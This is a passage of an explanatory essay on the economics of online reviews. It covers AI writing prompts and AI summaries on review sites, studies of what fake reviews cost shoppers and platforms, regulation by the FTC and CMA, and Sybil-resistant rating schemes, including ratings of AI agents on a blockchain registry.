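In *AI in the Pen*, Wang, Liang and Wei (2025) studied its effects using 1.56 million reviews from seven American cities. To account for seasonal changes, they compared the change after late April 2023 with the change at the same point in 2022. Reviews became 4.8% longer, and the extra text covered all three topics, with the largest increase for service. The number of reviews fell by 2.5%, and reviews received 3.7% fewer helpfulness votes. Together, the changes in length and number suggest that Yelp ended up with about 2% more text from fewer people.

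People who had never held an Elite badge responded more. Their reviews got 4.6% longer and they wrote 2.2% fewer of them, compared with 2.8% and 0.8% for people who had held one. A checklist may make a short review feel inadequate and lead people who would have written two lines to write nothing. But helpfulness votes fell about three times as much for people who had held a badge.

ChatGPT was spreading in the same months and could have affected the results. To check for this, Wang and colleagues compared Yelp reviews with reviews of the same restaurants on Google, which had no such prompts, and got similar results for the number of reviews and the votes. The figure for the number of reviews covers only weeks in which a restaurant got at least one, so it could miss an increase in the number of weeks with no reviews.

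They attribute the lost votes to broader reviews being harder to read, but the evidence is thin. Their measure of topic breadth rose by only 0.2%, and one of their three readability measures showed slightly easier text. Readers may just not care about some of the added topics, such as the ambiance of a noodle bar. Whatever the reason, the prompts made reviews more complete but not more useful to readers, and led to fewer reviews on the site.

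### What summaries do to later reviews

Tripadvisor began putting AI summaries above the reviews of some hotels in November 2023. Cheng, Gao and colleagues, in *The Effect of Review Summary*, followed 619 of these hotels for three months before and after the change, and compared their Tripadvisor reviews with those on Expedia, which had no summaries. The number of monthly reviews on Tripadvisor fell by about 18% relative to Expedia. The Tripadvisor reviews also became less concrete and 3.9% shorter, and their average rating rose by 0.056 stars.

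Reviews from experienced reviewers fell slightly more than those from beginners, and unprompted reviews fell slightly more than those hotels had solicited. Cheng and colleagues think some people saw the summary and felt they had nothing to add. The reviews people still wrote were closer to the summary in topic, tone and length, though the shift in topic was clear only among inexperienced reviewers. The summaries were mostly very positive, which may have raised the ratings.

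An 18% fall in honest reviews does little damage if it affects all kinds equally. Suppose a product has 88 honest reviews and 12 fakes, and the honest ones fall to 72. The share of fakes rises from 12% to 14%, and the highest estimate of quality that a review can support in Knapp's model falls from 0.74 to 0.73.

But the fall was uneven. The share of strongly negative reviews fell by 1.2 percentage points overall and by 2.1 points at hotels with fewer than four stars, with no clear change at hotels with four or more. Complaints are the reviews buyers need most. In the earlier example from Glazer and colleagues, one honest complaint cancelled out two glowing reviews.

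A more cheerful explanation for the missing complaints is that summaries may steer travellers away from hotels they would have disliked. Cheng, Gao and colleagues examine how summaries affect the match between travellers and hotels in *"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality*. If better matching explains the change, a higher average rating accurately reflects guests' experiences, though it is still a poor guide for a traveller with different tastes.

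Studies of shopping sites, by contrast, have found that summaries increase the number of reviews. Sun and Tong (2026), in *Amplifying or Muting?*, found that AI summaries on Amazon led to more later reviews of women's sweaters and had no significant effect on ratings. The increase was larger where the information about a sweater was controversial. Wang and colleagues also cite research by Su and others that found summaries on an e-commerce site led to more reviews.

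The effect on content varies too. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Review Contributions*, found that reviewers on two large Chinese travel sites tried to offer something the summary lacked, which is nearly the opposite of the imitation on Tripadvisor. When a site summarised only text, more reviewers added photos, and text-only reviews contained more new information. When the summary also covered photos, more people posted text alone, and the photos that others posted were more original.

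It is therefore too early to say that summaries cause people to stop writing reviews. They probably discourage some people whose point is already in the summary, but prompt other reviews by bringing in more customers or giving readers something to disagree with.

Wang, Tong and Dong (2025), in *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*, report a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com in which an AI summary of reviews raised the booking rate. Users also shifted attention from detailed reviews to looking at other hotels. Summaries increased bookings most when they added something that wasn't obvious from the reviews.

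A traveller who compares six hotels by their summaries may well choose better than one who reads forty reviews of a single hotel. But she relies on what the summaries include, and *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) finds that Amazon's summaries give fake reviews too much weight. Someone who writes reviews to help strangers also has less reason to describe the odd smell in room 214 if few people will read about it.

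### Checking the experience instead of the author

Platforms disagree about whether honest customers may use AI to write reviews. According to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, Amazon and Trustpilot said in late 2024 that they would allow AI-assisted reviews if they reflected a genuine experience, while Yelp required reviewers to write their own text.

A ban on synthetic text would miss most fakes if figures from the Transparency Company, a firm that detects fake reviews, are roughly right. It examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services and judged nearly 14%, or about 10 million, to be probably fake. It was highly confident that 2.3 million reviews were partly or entirely AI-generated. Even if all of those were fake, a ban would catch less than a quarter of the suspected total. The firm may have missed some synthetic reviews, which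 would raise that share, but some of those it found were probably honest, which would lower it.

A ban also does the most harm to the honest customers who gain most from AI. ABC News reports that some people who aren't native English speakers use it to get the language of their reviews right. If a site deletes those reviews, they learn not to write more.

Requiring reviewers to disclose AI use has a similar effect, though it sounds milder. In the second experiment, readers rated a review 0.64 points less helpful when it was labeled as a customer's words edited by ChatGPT. A seller who plants fifty reviews will leave the label off, so only customers who follow the rule will have their reviews marked down.

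Yelp has reasons to require people to write their own reviews. A chatbot that expands three words of notes into a paragraph has to add details, and it may invent a friendly waiter, so a customer who did visit the restaurant can post a review that is partly false. Yelp's rule prevents this. Making reviewers responsible for every factual claim would also prevent it, without punishing a customer who only wanted her grammar fixed. Yelp also has no record that a reviewer ate at a restaurant, so if it ignores the wording, it has less evidence than Amazon that a review is real.

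A site can check a reviewer's experience the same way whether or not AI wrote the review. It can look at whether the account placed an order, made a booking or uploaded a receipt, and whether the reviewer later got the money back. A customer who used a chatbot would pass, while a recruited reviewer who typed his praise by hand would fail if the site could find the refund. Sherry He, one of the researchers who tracked Amazon sellers through Facebook groups, told ABC News that platforms should concentrate on how bad actors behave and not discourage legitimate users from turning to AI.

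The check has to cover more than the purchase, since nearly all of the recruits in those groups had made one. Sites also need to allow reviews from customers without paperwork, such as a friend who came to dinner but didn't pay. They could publish these reviews without the mark and let readers give them less weight.

Knight and colleagues suggest expanding programmes like Yelp's Elite badge, arguing that a badge assures readers that a review isn't fake. But their experiments tested verified visits, not badges for writing many good reviews. Max Spero, chief executive of the detection company Pangram, told ABC News that many of the AI-generated reviews he found on Yelp seemed to come from people trying to post enough to become Elite. Fraudsters want the badge too, because it makes their profiles look more realistic, and chatbots make it easier to earn.

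## What fake reviews cost buyers and whether platforms gain by removing them

A platform spends money checking orders and refunds, and it may also lose sales when it removes fake reviews. Amazon takes a share of the price even when a fake review misleads a shopper into buying a bad kettle. How hard platforms try to remove fakes therefore depends on how fakes affect their own revenue. If platforms have too little financial reason to remove them, the harm to buyers is the main argument for requiring it by law.

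### Misinformation and mistrust

Gandhi and colleagues separate two ways in which fake reviews distort a market, misinformation and mistrust. Suppose a good kettle deserves 4.5 stars, a poor one deserves 3.5, and both cost $30. Misinformation occurs when the poor kettle's seller buys enough reviews to reach 4.5, so trusting shoppers can't tell the two apart and some choose the wrong one. Mistrust occurs when shoppers know that some sellers cheat, but not which ones. They expect less of both kettles, and a few don't buy one at all. The honest seller then loses sales even if none of his competitors has ever bought a review.

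Prices respond to both. The poor kettle's seller can charge more because his rating is inflated, while the good kettle's seller can no longer charge as much despite his honest one. If the good kettle's price drops to $28, a shopper who would have bought it anyway saves $2. Fake reviews could therefore leave shoppers worse or better off overall, and finding out which requires data.

The researchers began with the roughly 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers had recruited reviewers on Facebook. To estimate how many of a product's reviews were fake, they looked for people who had given five stars to several products that the shared-reviewer classifier flagged for buying reviews. About 7% of the reviewers they checked had done this. On average, these people wrote 47% of the five-star reviews of products whose sellers were known to have bought fakes, but only 0.6% of the reviews of honest sellers'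 products.

With those reviews removed, the products that bought fakes looked much worse. In the model, every review is either positive or negative, and quality is the chance that a real customer leaves a positive one. Average quality was 0.41 for products that bought fakes and 0.64 for honest ones. The true gap may be smaller, because the method probably mislabels some generous but honest reviewers. Still, the gap is evidence against the theories in which better sellers fake more.

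Fake reviews can hide a gap of this size almost completely. If 38% of a product's reviews are fake and all of the fakes are positive, a product with a quality of 0.41 gets 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.41, or 63%, positive reviews, compared with 64% for the average honest product.

### What shoppers know

Gandhi and colleagues surveyed 401 Amazon customers in July 2023 to find out how suspicious shoppers are. Each person saw ten product pages and estimated the chance that each product's seller had bought fake reviews. The researchers randomly varied the star rating and the number of reviews on each page. They knew which products' sellers had bought fakes, so they could pay people according to how accurate their estimates were.

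The payment scheme rewarded people for exaggerating. Someone who answered 40% earned 40 cents if the product had bought fakes and 60 cents if it hadn't. If she thought the chance was 40%, that answer earned her 52 cents on average, but an answer of 0% would have earned her 60. Few people seem to have noticed, since most answers weren't extreme, but the results are closer to ordinary survey opinions than to predictions made under a scheme that rewards honest answers.

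When the researchers asked shoppers directly how many of 100 random Amazon products had sellers who bought fake reviews, the average answer was 31. The share in the researchers' data was 19%, so shoppers were somewhat too suspicious.

They were much worse at judging individual products. On average, they put the chance that a product had bought fake reviews at 42% for products that had and 39% for products that hadn't. In a follow-up with 100 people, most chose to read a sample of the reviews, and those who did put the chance at 35.2% for products that had bought fakes and 34.8% for products that hadn't.

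Shoppers relied on the wrong evidence, growing more suspicious as the star rating rose and paying little attention to the number of reviews. *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews* (Gandhi and Hollenbeck, 2023), an earlier presentation of the study, gives the true shares for comparison. About 40% of the observations of products with fewer than 26 reviews involved a product that bought fakes, compared with about 16% for products with more than 1,010. Shoppers' guesses averaged 38% for the first group and 42% for the second. The sample contains far more cheating than Amazon as a whole, so the direction of the difference is more useful than the percentages. A long review history is harder to fake because the seller has to recruit more reviewers.

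### A marketplace without fakes

The researchers also used weekly sales of about 3,800 products to measure how shoppers respond to price and apparent quality. By their estimate, a 1% rise in the quality shoppers expect increases a typical product's sales by about 1.5%. They then simulated the market with and without fake reviews, and with trusting and wary shoppers. In each simulation, sellers could reset their prices, and a week's sales affected a product's later search position and its number of honest reviews.

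The table is based on the results in the December 2024 draft. Each figure is a change from a market with no fakes and full trust.

| | Fakes, trusting shoppers | No fakes, wary shoppers | Fakes and wary shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' welfare | −0.8% | +0.2% | −0.7% |
| Units sold by sellers who buy fakes | +28% | −3% | +25% |
| Units sold by honest sellers | −2.6% | −1.5% | −4.1% |
| Profits of sellers who buy fakes | +30% | −3.5% | +28% |
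| Profits of honest sellers | −3.2% | −1.7% | −4.9% |
| Amazon's revenue | +0.7% | −1.7% | −1.0% |

The last column is closest to the real market. Nearly all of the harm to shoppers there comes from misinformation, because shoppers who believe false ratings buy worse products. Mistrust also leads to mistakes, but they tend to be small, such as choosing a kettle that is nearly as good. With prices held fixed, mistrust alone cost shoppers about a cent each. When sellers could change their prices, shoppers gained about three cents.

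That gain from mistrust may not last. Shoppers benefit because honest sellers can no longer charge more for a good record, but that premium also gives sellers a reason to keep their products good. The simulation holds each product's quality fixed, and sellers in it can't start or stop cheating in response to the market. Over several years, honest sellers who earn 5% less might cut corners, leave or start buying reviews themselves.

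Many honest sellers have a reason to start buying fake reviews. In the simulation, most sellers who bought fakes recovered the cost of their first one within a few quarters. About half of the products whose sellers bought none would also have broken even within two years. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that moral qualms and fear of punishment help to hold honest sellers back.

### How much buyers lose

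The December 2024 draft puts the average loss at around $0.24, or 1% of the median product's price. Another passage gives $0.15, and dividing the simulated total loss by the number of units sold gives $0.21. All three figures are small, partly because the averages include the many shoppers who bought an honest product and may have paid less for it.

A shopper who falls for a fake review loses much more. In the simulation, fakes led shoppers to buy about 168,000 more units from sellers who cheated. If those purchases accounted for the entire loss, shoppers would have lost about $6.40 on each, on products with a median price of around $24. This is a rough estimate, since other shoppers also lost or gained from price changes.

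An experiment found a much higher average loss. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, recruited 10,000 UK adults in February 2020 to shop on a site that looked like Amazon. Participants picked a product type (headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners), then chose one of five equally priced products. The consumer group Which? had tested all five and rated one a "Best Buy" and one a "Don't Buy", but the site didn't show those ratings. A lottery gave some participants the product they chose, so everyone had a reason to choose carefully.

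About 10% of people who saw only informative reviews chose the Don't Buy product. Raising its rating to 4.8 stars, which also moved it up the search page, increased that share by 5.8 percentage points. Adding fake written praise increased it by about 6 more points. Another 1,000 people were given full information about the products and asked how much they would pay for each. Based on their answers, the inflated stars and fake text together cost shoppers in the experiment about 12 cents for every dollar spent.

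The 12-cent figure looks high even for this experiment. Only about 12 in 100 participants switched to the Don't Buy product, so for the figure to be right, each of them would have to have lost about as much as the product's full price. The design also makes fakes unusually harmful. Participants chose among only five products, one of which had fake reviews that raised its rating by 1.4 stars on average. They couldn't decline to buy, and sellers couldn't change prices. In the Amazon simulation, fakes raised ratings by about 0.7 stars and honest sellers responded by cutting prices. The 1% estimate is therefore a better guide to the average Amazon purchase. The experiment is more useful for judging what can happen when a heavily promoted bad product is one of a handful on the page.

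In the same experiment, Akesson and colleagues showed one group careless fakes. Some praised a face cream instead of the product being sold, and in others the writers admitted that the seller had paid them. These misled people about as much as the more plausible fakes did. A seller who replaces clumsy text with fluent text from a language model may therefore gain little per review. Language models would do more harm by increasing the number of fakes.

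People who shopped online more often were more affected by the fake reviews, and also spent less time on the task. People who said they didn't trust reviews lost about 8 cents per dollar, compared with 13 cents for those who did.

Small average losses add up across a large market. According to Penn State, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has estimated that successfully fighting fake reviews would raise consumer welfare by as much as $15 billion. The Amazon estimate gives a similar figure, since 1% of roughly $1.2 trillion a year in US online retail sales is $12 billion. That calculation assumes fake reviews do as much harm in the rest of online retail as in the product categories the researchers studied.

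### Whether Amazon gains by removing fakes

Gandhi and colleagues changed their conclusion about Amazon between versions of their study. In a 2023 presentation, they concluded that fake reviews increase the platform's profits. In the December 2024 draft, they likewise argued that Amazon would lose a little revenue if it eliminated both fake reviews and the mistrust they cause. In the August 2025 version, they concluded that fake reviews "ultimately harm the platform".

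The newer conclusion is better supported. In the 2024 draft's results table, Amazon already earned about 1% less with fake reviews and wary shoppers than with neither, although the text described a small gain. Revenue was also 0.2% lower with fake reviews in the 2023 presentation.

These differences are small because two larger effects nearly cancel out. Amazon takes a percentage of each sale, so it earns more when shoppers overestimate products and less when they distrust ratings. The balance depends on how suspicious shoppers are, which the researchers measured in their 2023 survey. If synthetic text has made shoppers more suspicious since then, fakes probably cost Amazon more now.

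A platform can lose money from fake reviews overall and still have little reason to remove them. The 2024 results allow a comparison of three things Amazon could do, starting from a market with fakes and wary shoppers:

- If it removes the fakes quietly and shoppers stay wary, its revenue falls by 0.8%. Products that bought fakes lose sales, and honest ones don't gain enough to make up for it.
- If it removes the fakes and shoppers come to trust ratings fully, its revenue rises by 1.0%.
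- If it keeps the fakes but persuades shoppers that ratings are honest, its revenue rises by 1.7%.

The third course is the most profitable for Amazon and the worst for shoppers. It probably couldn't last, because shoppers would keep getting products that didn't match their ratings. Amazon's revenue depends on what shoppers believe about fake reviews, so removing them helps only if shoppers find out. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports that Amazon currently removes them quietly. According to its summary of the study, the most profitable strategy is to convince the public that the platform polices fakes heavily while blocking only enough of them to be credible.

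The simulation covers commission on sales but leaves out other reasons for a platform to act, such as lawsuits, bad publicity and shoppers switching to another site, as well as the cost of enforcement. Its results are still consistent with what other researchers saw on Amazon in 2020, when the company deleted many fake reviews but seldom seemed to punish the sellers.

### Warning shoppers

If platforms gain from removing fakes only when shoppers know about it, public warnings may suit them better than quiet deletion. Akesson and colleagues tested a general warning by showing some participants a banner at the top of the page that said some reviews might be fake and explained how to spot them. The banner reduced the number who chose the Don't Buy product by 23% and cut the harm from fakes by about 44%. It worked about equally well across income and education levels.

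Most of the people the warning banner helped chose a mediocre product instead of the bad one, and it didn't lead more people to choose the best one. The banner mainly told shoppers to rely less on star ratings, which helped them avoid a bad product but didn't show them which was good. Putting a warning like this on every page would also make shoppers doubt honest sellers.

When Yelp suspects a business of manipulating its reviews, it puts a prominent "Consumer Alert" on the business's page, usually for about 90 days. A George Mason University study of these alerts suggests that businesses caught using fake praise can damage their reputation and lose consumers' trust, according to WTXL's *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026). One of the study's researchers said Yelp relies substantially on reports from consumers to find such businesses.

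Alerting shoppers to fake reviews makes buying them riskier than deletion does, because a seller whose fakes are deleted loses only what he paid for them, while an alert can also drive away customers who would have come without any fakes. An alert also shows shoppers that the platform is looking for fakes, which quiet removal doesn't. *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* (2026) examines how alerts on Yelp and TripAdvisor affect people's opinions of the business and the platform, among other effects, and concludes that the platform benefits.

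Amazon has less to gain from alerts than Yelp does. Yelp earns most of its money from advertising and none from a diner's bill, whereas Amazon would lose its commission on each sale that an alert prevented. A mistaken alert would also seriously harm an honest seller, so a platform would need more than a classifier's flag, such as evidence of a refund or a recruiting post.

A platform can also offer sellers an honest way to get early reviews. In Amazon's Vine programme, sellers openly give away products but can't choose the reviewers or control what they write, so giving away a bad product would hurt them. Gandhi and colleagues cite a study of a similar system on the Chinese marketplace Taobao, which found that sellers of better products were more likely to take part and that the market worked better as a result.

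### What the law adds

In the United States, an FTC rule against buying and selling fake reviews took effect in October 2024. It also covers AI-written reviews attributed to customers who don't exist. The penalty can be almost $52,000 per violation, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Even a small chance of a penalty that large could deter a seller. A typical fake costs about $20, and if the FTC fined sellers the full amount for one in every 2,600 fakes, the expected cost per fake would double.

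Enforcement has been limited. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations of the rule. In October 2026 it accused Digital Forensics Corporation, which sold help to victims of sextortion, of defrauding customers out of millions of dollars with false promises and deceptive reviews, and a federal court halted the business. The reviews were one part of a larger alleged fraud. A seller who gives away a few dozen phone cases in return for praise is a much less likely target, particularly if he is based abroad.

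The FTC also tried to act against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool with an option for generating reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that a user could enter a few words and get a review full of specifics she had never mentioned. An order that December barred Rytr from offering the service. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that the tool had legitimate uses and that the possibility of fraud didn't make it illegal. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. The reversal probably had little effect on the supply of fake reviews, because any general chatbot can write them.

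The US rule also does little to change Amazon's incentives, because it exempts businesses that merely host other people's reviews. UK law, by contrast, has required platforms to take reasonable and proportionate steps against fakes since April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine those that don't up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court. If quiet removal cost a platform 0.8% of its revenue, as in the Amazon simulation, an 8% chance of the maximum fine would be enough to offset the loss.

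The CMA had already secured commitments from the two largest review platforms under older law. In January 2025 Google agreed to put warnings, similar to Yelp's alerts, on the profiles of UK businesses that used fake reviews to raise their ratings. It also agreed to block new reviews of those businesses and to delete all reviews of repeat offenders for at least six months. In June 2025 Amazon agreed to improve its detection of fake reviews and to penalise sellers who use them to boost their ratings, including by banning them.

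In the simulation, a platform's most profitable strategy is to advertise its policing and leave many of the fakes in place. A platform could meet its duty on paper this way unless the CMA audits published reviews as described earlier.

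## What happens when identities are as cheap as words

Bans and fines work only if a seller can't return under another name. Sellers also pay recruits only because believable accounts are scarce. If the seller of the $25 product on Amazon could run such accounts himself, a fake review would cost him $3.64 plus postage instead of $19.37. There would then be much less reason to think that accounts and purchases protect reviews. In at least one market, where people rate AI agents on a public ledger, accounts already cost almost nothing.

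### Why a site can't count people by itself

Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, without a central authority, one party can always pose as many parties, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination.

Suppose a site asks each new account to solve a puzzle that keeps one computer busy for a minute. An attacker with ten computers can pass as ten people, so the test works only if everyone has about the same computing power. If accounts can take the test at different times, a single computer can pass as any number of people, so the site would also have to test everyone at once.

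According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, only certification by a trusted authority could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, and the authority must ensure that each person gets exactly one identity. A review site could ask for a passport, but it would lose customers who have no papers or who don't want their names attached to a review of a clinic. It would still get fake reviews from real people, such as the recruits on Facebook.

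### The dues that newcomers pay

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) found that a good deal of cooperation can survive even when anyone can drop a bad reputation and start again, if established players treat newcomers badly until they have "paid their dues".

The kettle seller from the beginning earns $10 on a sound kettle and $25 on a defective one, and buyers stop dealing with him after one defective sale. If a new name is free, he can sell one defective kettle under each name and earn $25 on every sale.

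Buyers can remove the temptation to cheat by paying a newcomer no more than $15 for his first kettle. A defective kettle costs the seller $5, so if he cheats on his first sale and starts again under a new name, he earns $10 a sale, which is no more than he would earn honestly. Waiting to cheat doesn't help him either, because the extra $15 he makes by cheating only covers the $15 discount he must give under his next name.

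An honest newcomer gets the same treatment. He pays $20 for a sound kettle, loses $5 on his first sale and is ahead only after the second, so someone with only one kettle to sell stays away. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation in their model, so mistreating newcomers is a consequence of letting people change names freely. An entry fee of $15 would let buyers trust newcomers from the start, but it would keep out people who expect to earn little.

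A review site that gives new accounts less weight imposes the same kind of dues on new reviewers. First-time reviewers are common on sites such as Trustpilot, so giving them very little weight would largely discount the opinions of many honest customers. A fraudster with a thousand accounts can wait out a probation period more easily than a customer who writes one review a year, particularly if a language model keeps the accounts active with plausible reviews.

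### Scores that start from one buyer

A site can also change how it calculates the score. Most sites count every account equally, and Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no useful score of this kind can be immune to Sybil identities. Their result covers any symmetric system, which Traupman defines as one where the scores don't depend on which account is which.

A fraudster can build a copy of the honest market out of fake accounts, with his own shop in place of the most trusted seller. The copy has the same pattern of ratings as the original, so a symmetric score must rate his shop as highly as that seller.

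Cheng and Friedman also showed that certain asymmetric scores are Sybil-proof, according to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021). An asymmetric score can start from the people or shops that a particular buyer already trusts.

Suppose Ana has spent $30 at a bookshop. Bruno, a stranger to her, has spent $50 at the same bookshop and $40 at a kettle shop called North. A rival, South, has no real customers. Ana's score for a kettle shop is the amount of spending that connects her to it through shops she already uses, limited by the smallest amount along the route. The route to North runs through $30, $50 and $40, so North has a score of 30 and a customer count of 1.

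| What South's owner does | South's customer count | Ana's score for South | Money he loses, apart from fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Opens 1,000 accounts that each pay South $100 | 1,000 | 0 | $0 |
| Also spends 3 cents at the bookshop from each account | 1,000 | 30 | $30 |

The $100 payments cost him nothing because he is paying himself. They put him ahead on customer count by a thousand to one, but none of the accounts is linked to a shop Ana uses. To match North he has to spend $30 at the bookshop, and he saves nothing by spreading the money over more accounts.

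Starting from one buyer doesn't prevent manipulation if the score counts the wrong thing. If Ana's score counted the bookshop customers who also used the kettle shop, South's owner could beat North by buying a one-cent bookmark with each of two accounts.

### A registry where anyone can rate

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied a market with nearly free accounts and no built-in defence of this kind. The market uses ERC-8004, a standard for listing and rating AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can write to for a small fee. The standard launched on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and a few days later on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. By May 13, the three blockchains held about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings.

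Anyone except an agent's owner can rate it. The owner can get around this rule by opening another account, called a wallet, and moving a little money into it. Raters don't have to show that they have used the agent, and on each blockchain at least 98.7% of ratings came without evidence of a payment or a completed task. The standard's designers left it to other services to filter out bad ratings, and most of those services don't exist yet.

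Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers who appeared to be working together, then recalculated the scores without them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
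| Rated agents left with no ratings once these are gone | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

One more top rating was enough to lift the median agent's average above 90 out of 100, so changing a score cost a few cents at most. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median had received only 70 cents, but that was still 259 times what it cost to manipulate the score.

If all the flagged ratings on Base were fake, the contamination rate was about 93%. By Knapp's formula, even a perfect review would then raise a buyer's estimate only from 0.5, the guess with no reviews, to 0.51.

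A rating cost 20 times as much on Ethereum as on Base, and Ethereum had the smallest share of flagged ratings, which fits the idea that cost deters fakes. But 5.5 cents is a weak deterrent, and the three blockchains differ in other ways.

The registry is also an extreme case. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration that listed a service, so few real customers could have rated them. An established review site would already have millions of honest reviews when its accounts became free, so the registry is better evidence about new markets, where fakers can outnumber customers from the first day.

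### How the flagging worked and how it could err

A new wallet is empty, so its owner can't post a rating until someone sends it money for the fee. Xiong and colleagues looked up which wallet first sent money to each reviewer. They flagged reviewers who shared a source of first money, whether it reached them directly or through other wallets. They also linked reviewers on different blockchains if the same wallet had funded them.

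This could flag strangers, because many people buy their first digital currency from an exchange, and two customers of the same exchange may receive it from the same wallet. The researchers ignored money that came from smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), but they don't mention excluding exchanges. A company that added money to its customers' wallets as a promotion could also make those customers look as if they were working together.

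The method also misses fraud. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 were never used again. The flag didn't cover these wallets because their first money came from a contract. Xiong and colleagues found them separately, by tracing who had triggered the payments.

The largest groups are hard to explain as coincidence. On BNB Smart Chain, one wallet funded 20 reviewers who posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. These reviewers wrote about three-quarters of the ratings on that blockchain, so the finding there would largely hold even if every other flagged reviewer were legitimate.

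Coordinated reviewers aren't necessarily dishonest, though. A company that tested thousands of agents from several wallets and recorded the results would look much the same. But the flagged ratings on Ethereum look like promotion. They appeared on 81% of the rated agents that had a valid registration and a service to sell. Among those that also had other ratings, they raised the median score by 15.9 points. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged ratings typically lowered the scores of agents that also had other ratings, which isn't what a seller buying praise would want.

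### Ratings that follow a buyer's payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind Ana's score to a real market. Its data are 66 million payments from March to August 2026, worth $6.1 million in total, on x402, a system that lets software pay for web services in digital dollars. The median payment was one cent. To rate a provider that is new to a buyer, Anduin follows payments from the buyer to a provider she already uses, from that provider to its other customers, and from those customers to the new provider.

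The researchers compared several ways of adding up the routes. Suppose Ana has spent $4 with a provider. Another customer has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to a new one, and a third has paid $1 to each. The strictest rule, which often produced ties, limits the total to Ana's own spending, so the new provider scores 4. The rule that worked best counts Ana's $4 once for each customer who links her to the new provider, so her limit rises to $8 and the new provider scores 8.

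Under either rule, a fraudster who spends m dollars at honest providers can't raise his own rating above m, however many accounts he opens. His fake customers have to reach Ana through a provider she uses, and he can't recover what they pay that provider.

The researchers tested the ratings on 813 buyers who later paid a provider that was new to them. Each buyer's list had 381 candidate providers on average. Anduin's best version ranked the provider the buyer chose first for 22.8% of buyers. Counting shared customers did about as well, at 23.2%, but a plain count of customers reached only 3.7%.

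The difference was in the cost of cheating. A fraudster would have to spend $8,259 to rank first for all 813 buyers, which is 20% of what those buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. The same result would cost $358 if the ranking used a count of shared customers.

The protection is weaker for the buyers most worth deceiving. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612, and a fraudster could take first place on that buyer's list for $291. A place in the top 25 on all 813 buyers' lists would cost $554. Those prices would deter someone selling one-cent services, but not someone who expects to win a large customer.

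The guarantee also assumes that the fraudster owns none of the providers Ana already uses. If he first sells her something cheap and useful, his fake customers can "pay" that provider at no real cost. The strictest rule still limits his new provider's rating to what Ana has spent, but under the other rule the rating grows with the number of fake accounts.

Honest newcomers are at a disadvantage. A buyer with no payment history gets no ratings, and Ramji and colleagues suggest starting such buyers on vetted lists. A new provider has no rating until someone connected to the buyer tries it. Even among the 813 active buyers, about 9% chose a provider that wasn't on their list.

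A payment also shows only that somebody bought something. If software pays the same provider every day, the service is presumably satisfactory, but people buy kettles too rarely for repeat purchases to quickly show whether a kettle is good. A shopping site could use payment links to decide whose reviews to trust, but it would still need the reviews to judge such products.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a similar network to limit buyers' losses. Each link has a limit on the payments it can support, and a payment goes through only if there is enough unused trust between the buyer and the seller. The system sets that much trust aside until the buyer gives feedback, and a complaint removes it permanently. In one example, two honest agents each trust a malicious agent up to a limit of 10. The malicious agent can create any number of accounts behind its own, with limits of 1,000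 between them, but the honest agents never have more than 20 at risk in total.

A new seller must buy its first link from one of several trusted accounts that the system's founders chose in advance. The fee is nonrefundable and equals the trust the seller gains, so a seller who wants to accept a first order of $20 must pay $20. This turns Friedman and Resnick's dues into a fee that a fraudster must pay again under every new name. It also brings back a small central authority, since the system depends on the founders choosing trustworthy accounts.

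### Limiting what an unproven reviewer can change

Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed a different defence in 2007, the influence limiter. It suits a site that predicts what each buyer will like and later learns whether she did. Every reviewer starts with very little influence over the predictions and gains more only by improving them.

Suppose the site puts the chance that Ana will like a kettle at 50%, and a new reviewer's rating would raise it to 90% at full weight. If his weight is 1%, the prediction moves 1% of the way, to 50.4%. Ana buys the kettle and reports that she likes it. A 50% prediction then has a squared error of 0.25 and a 90% prediction has 0.01, so the reviewer's weight rises by 1% of the difference, to 1.24%. If she had disliked the kettle, the 90% prediction's error would have been 0.81, and his weight would have fallen to 0.44%.

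A reviewer can therefore do harm only by using up weight that he started with or earned by being right. A thousand fake accounts that each start with a weight of 1% can add at most 10 to the total squared error of Ana's predictions, net of any help they gave. That is like being completely wrong about ten products. If each account starts with 0.001%, they can add at most 0.01.

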